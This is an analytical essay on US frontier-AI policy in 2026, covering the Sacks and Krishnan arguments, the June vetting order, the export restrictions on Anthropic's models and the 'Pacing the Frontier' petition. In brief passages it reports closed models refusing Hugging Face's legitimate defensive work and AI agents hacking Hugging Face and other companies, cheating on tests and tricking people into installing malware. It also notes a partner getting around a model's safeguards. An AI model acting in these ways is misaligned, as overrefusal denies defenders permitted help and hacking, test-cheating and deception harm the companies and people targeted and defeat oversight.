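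Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the order that week, and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then phoned Trump to object. According to a Politico story cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like licensing and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump. Semafor reported that the three had helped persuade the White House to drop the order, but Musk publicly denied pressing for this, according to PYMNTS.

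Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a source who said Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order "just something doomers wanted".

Much of this comes from unnamed people, who may have exaggerated their own side's influence. But none of the reported objections was that AI was progressing slowly. Opponents still used the label "doomers" after dropping the argument behind it. In August 2025 Sacks used it for people whose forecasts he thought had failed. Nine months later, someone used it to dismiss an order about hacking abilities that a company had already demonstrated.

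Public opinion does not explain the postponement either. That week more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters wanted government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its questions may have been leading, but other polls also showed that most Americans wanted more regulation.

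### The voluntary order of 2 June

Trump signed a similar order less than two weeks later. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identified two notable changes. The early access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce gained a role in the consultations.

The text of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review works:

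1. Agencies design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and the government together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

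The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted that the order would change much, because the five main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. But CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of cyberattacks, so involving the National Security Agency could improve the tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was concerned that the government can widen or narrow its review without telling the public, because the threshold is classified, and that it might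 use a voluntary process to extract concessions.

The government soon went well beyond the order. On 12 June Anthropic said the Commerce Department had told it to keep every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Anthropic said officials had not identified a specific concern. Fortune (2026) reported a different account from Sacks, who said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

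Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Altman agreed, but told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sacks now objected, writing that Trump had been right to choose a "pro-innovation" strategy a year earlier and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

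The best evidence for his objection came from Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), which reported that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones in two cybersecurity evaluations. If so, holding back an American model would do little to protect hospitals. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which is evidence against his objection. Several investors and executives complained instead about case-by-case decisions. They wanted predictable rules, and one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

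The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, although Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations, according to Open Source For You's *Claude Models Restored As OpenAI Bends To Gated White House Previews*. Blocking a licensing law had not kept the government out of decisions about releases, since two leading companies needed its consent for a few weeks. There was no published standard or deadline for that consent, though a law could have set both.

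### Krishnan's "FDA for AI"

Krishnan left the White House at about the same time. On 3 July he told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He argued that under a central agency, companies would need lawyers to release a model and progress would suffer. He said this was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

At least one summary of the interview also has Krishnan saying that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". He wrote those words on X in August 2025. They do not appear in two news reports of the interview, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026), a Chinese account. The mistake would make Krishnan seem to be repeating the slowdown argument during a year of very fast progress.

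He said nearly the opposite in an interview on the podcast *Law, disrupted* on 28 July. He said that "we are riding this exponent", that models would keep improving faster, and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. He still opposed an approval agency, because he thought it would become slow whatever it regulated. He cited the FDA and nuclear power, and claimed that the government had not approved a reactor in more than 30 years. That is wrong, since regulators approved new reactors in Georgia in 2012, but his point that approval can take many years is fair.

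Krishnan denied that the administration had changed its mind. He said it had always opposed red tape and had always recognised the risks, as the 2025 Action Plan showed. He argued that someone still had to protect a water treatment plant in Indiana that could not afford a large security budget. He thought it reasonable for defenders of such systems to see a dangerous model a few days before attackers did, as long as this applied to very few models.

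The Action Plan did call for government testing, so his claim of consistency is partly right. His answer on whether the government could block a release was weaker. He called the question "theoretical and moot" because companies and officials cooperated so well, but six weeks earlier a government directive had led Anthropic to shut off two models.

He also had a new argument for open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to defend itself, but they refused because the work looked like hacking. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which helped. This is a good example of how safeguards can hinder defenders. It supports giving defenders better access, as the June order tried to do, but has little bearing on whether developers should have to report such incidents.

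### The petition and Sacks's reply

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" came out on the day of that podcast interview. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark were among the first signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for international tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

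In August, besides warning of queues, Sacks argued that a testing agency would handicap America against China and help Anthropic shut out competitors. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". This argument differs greatly from calling AGI overhyped, because it accepts that frontier AI is powerful and disagrees about who should hold it. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to propose rules that burdened frontier companies and exempted smaller ones. Fortune added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

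In a September post, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to. They were the frontier, he wrote, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Constantin (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported Sacks's view that liability and market pressure already disciplined them. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, took the post as exposing companies that did not really need the government's permission.

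Companies can slow down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. But a company that paused for long would fall behind, because rivals keep overtaking one another, as Sacks said in August 2025.

A joint pause avoids that problem but may be illegal. AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the plaintiffs are right, the companies cannot lawfully make the agreement Sacks recommended without the waiver he opposed. His suspicion of the waiver is still reasonable, because companies allowed to coordinate on safety might also coordinate on prices. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley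 and Rao, 2026) also called the request "a ruse" but proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. A narrow waiver covering only safety measures, with officials present at the meetings, would reduce the risk of price coordination.

### Whether liability is enough

Liability has advantages over an approval agency. Developers don't have to wait for approval, officials can't favour established companies, and the developer, which knows its product best, decides how to make it safe. Liability works well when the harm is moderate and easy to trace.

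Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose releasing a model now has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and waiting for better safeguards would remove the risk but cost the developer $3 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society is better off if the developer waits. But a developer worth $1 trillion, about what investors thought Anthropic was worth in May 2026, can lose only that much. Its expected loss from releasing the model is $1 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting. If victims could prove the cause only half the time, its expected loss would fall to $500 million. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

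Whether approval would replace liability, as Sacks fears, depends on how legislators write the law. The US Supreme Court has held that FDA approval blocks many lawsuits over medical devices but generally not those over brand-name drugs. Congress could therefore require testing and still let victims sue. Europe already combines regulation with liability. From 9 December 2026, its strict liability rules cover standalone software as a product, so victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. The AI Act still applies to the developers.

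Sacks also returned to his opponents' motives. On 16 September he suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The resignation had prompted new calls for reform. Even if it was orchestrated, that would not show whether liability was enough.

### Trump and Congress in the autumn

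Trump's own statements about AI varied that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The name suggests he did not consider superintelligence a fantasy. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His opposition to binding rules and his concern about China stayed constant.

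The administration also kept trying to override state laws. Its legislative framework of 20 March proposed a single national standard and mostly limited the federal role in frontier models to national security assessments, according to TBPN Digest's *White House science adviser Michael Kratsios unveils first comprehensive congressional AI framework* (2026). Officials pressed Republican legislators in states such as Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law.

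Congress remained the obstacle to preemption. In April Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, withdrew his support for a broad AI bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte was preparing, because he thought its federal safety standards were too weak to justify overriding state laws. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a narrower bill that would give CAISI a basis in law. In July Krishnan was still only "hopeful" that preemption would pass. At the start of December the three main frontier bills were still before Congress. Their plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department had moved the legislative debate towards the kind of agency Krishnan had ruled out.

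### Were the reasons new?

The advisers kept their conclusion through a year of fast progress either because the slowdown was never essential to their case or because they found new reasons to protect a conclusion they had already reached. If the second explanation is right, their main reasons in 2026 should be ones they did not give in 2025.

| Reason for opposing frontier rules | In 2025 | In 2026 |
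|---|---|---|
| AGI or a takeoff is not close | Sacks and Krishnan | No longer prominent; Krishnan expected rapid progress |
| Rules would help China | Sacks and Krishnan | Sacks and Trump |
| Light rules lead to licensing | Sacks, about SB 53 | Sacks, about the May order |
| Rules favour large companies or concentrate power | Sacks | Sacks |
| Existing law is enough | Sacks, mainly about criminal law | Sacks, mainly about product liability |
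| Companies can slow down by themselves | Not a main reason | Sacks |

Most of the reasons were old, which supports the view that the opponents' case never depended on the slowdown. The last reason was new, but opponents gave it in response to a new demand. In 2025, companies had not been asking for a waiver to slow down together. Sacks could also argue that 2026 did not refute him, because although AI had improved quickly, no company had pulled far ahead and no takeoff had occurred.

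The advisers are more open to criticism for counting slow progress against regulation without counting fast progress in its favour. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that frontier rules are worth having, and expects a fast year and a slow year to be equally likely. If a slow year would lower that 50% to 40%, a fast year must raise it to 60%, because the two results must average 50%. In November 2025 Sacks said that events were refuting the belief behind Biden's rules. By the same reasoning, the fast progress of 2026 should have made him somewhat more favourable to such rules, even if other considerations still outweighed it. His public arguments that year showed no sign of this.

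The slowdown was therefore probably a supporting argument for Sacks and Krishnan, who used it when it was convenient and later set it aside. Some officials did respond to evidence, and a model's demonstrated ability to hack changed more minds in the administration than years of forecasts had. Hassett had no record of sympathy for AI safety campaigners, yet within a month of the Mythos announcement he proposed an approval process similar to the one for drugs. Krishnan came to defend early government access to a few models.

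### The same test for supporters of regulation

Supporters of regulation also reached the same conclusion in 2025, when progress seemed slow, as in 2026, when it was plainly fast. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 3 September 2026), the lead sponsors of three state frontier laws said that reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software should be "a warning shot". When New York's Senate passed its bill in 2025, its sponsor had cited biological weapons and automated crime. The 2026 examples were different, but they were real incidents of roughly the kind that supporters had warned about, which is better evidence than a forecast.

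Their consistency is easy to defend for light duties such as incident reporting, since GPT-5's modest improvement was not a good reason to drop them, but harder to defend for strict measures. Anyone who says that fast progress in 2026 strengthened the case for letting the government block models has to accept that several slow years would weaken it. The petition is more consistent on this point than most proposals, because it asked for tools that governments would use only if AI began to advance too fast.

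OpenAI changed its position more than any other company. It supported the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, then supported the May order and helped write the petition in 2026. The change followed the evidence, including an attack by OpenAI's own agents on another company. But it also suited OpenAI, which had reason to look careful after the attack and would gain from a single federal standard.
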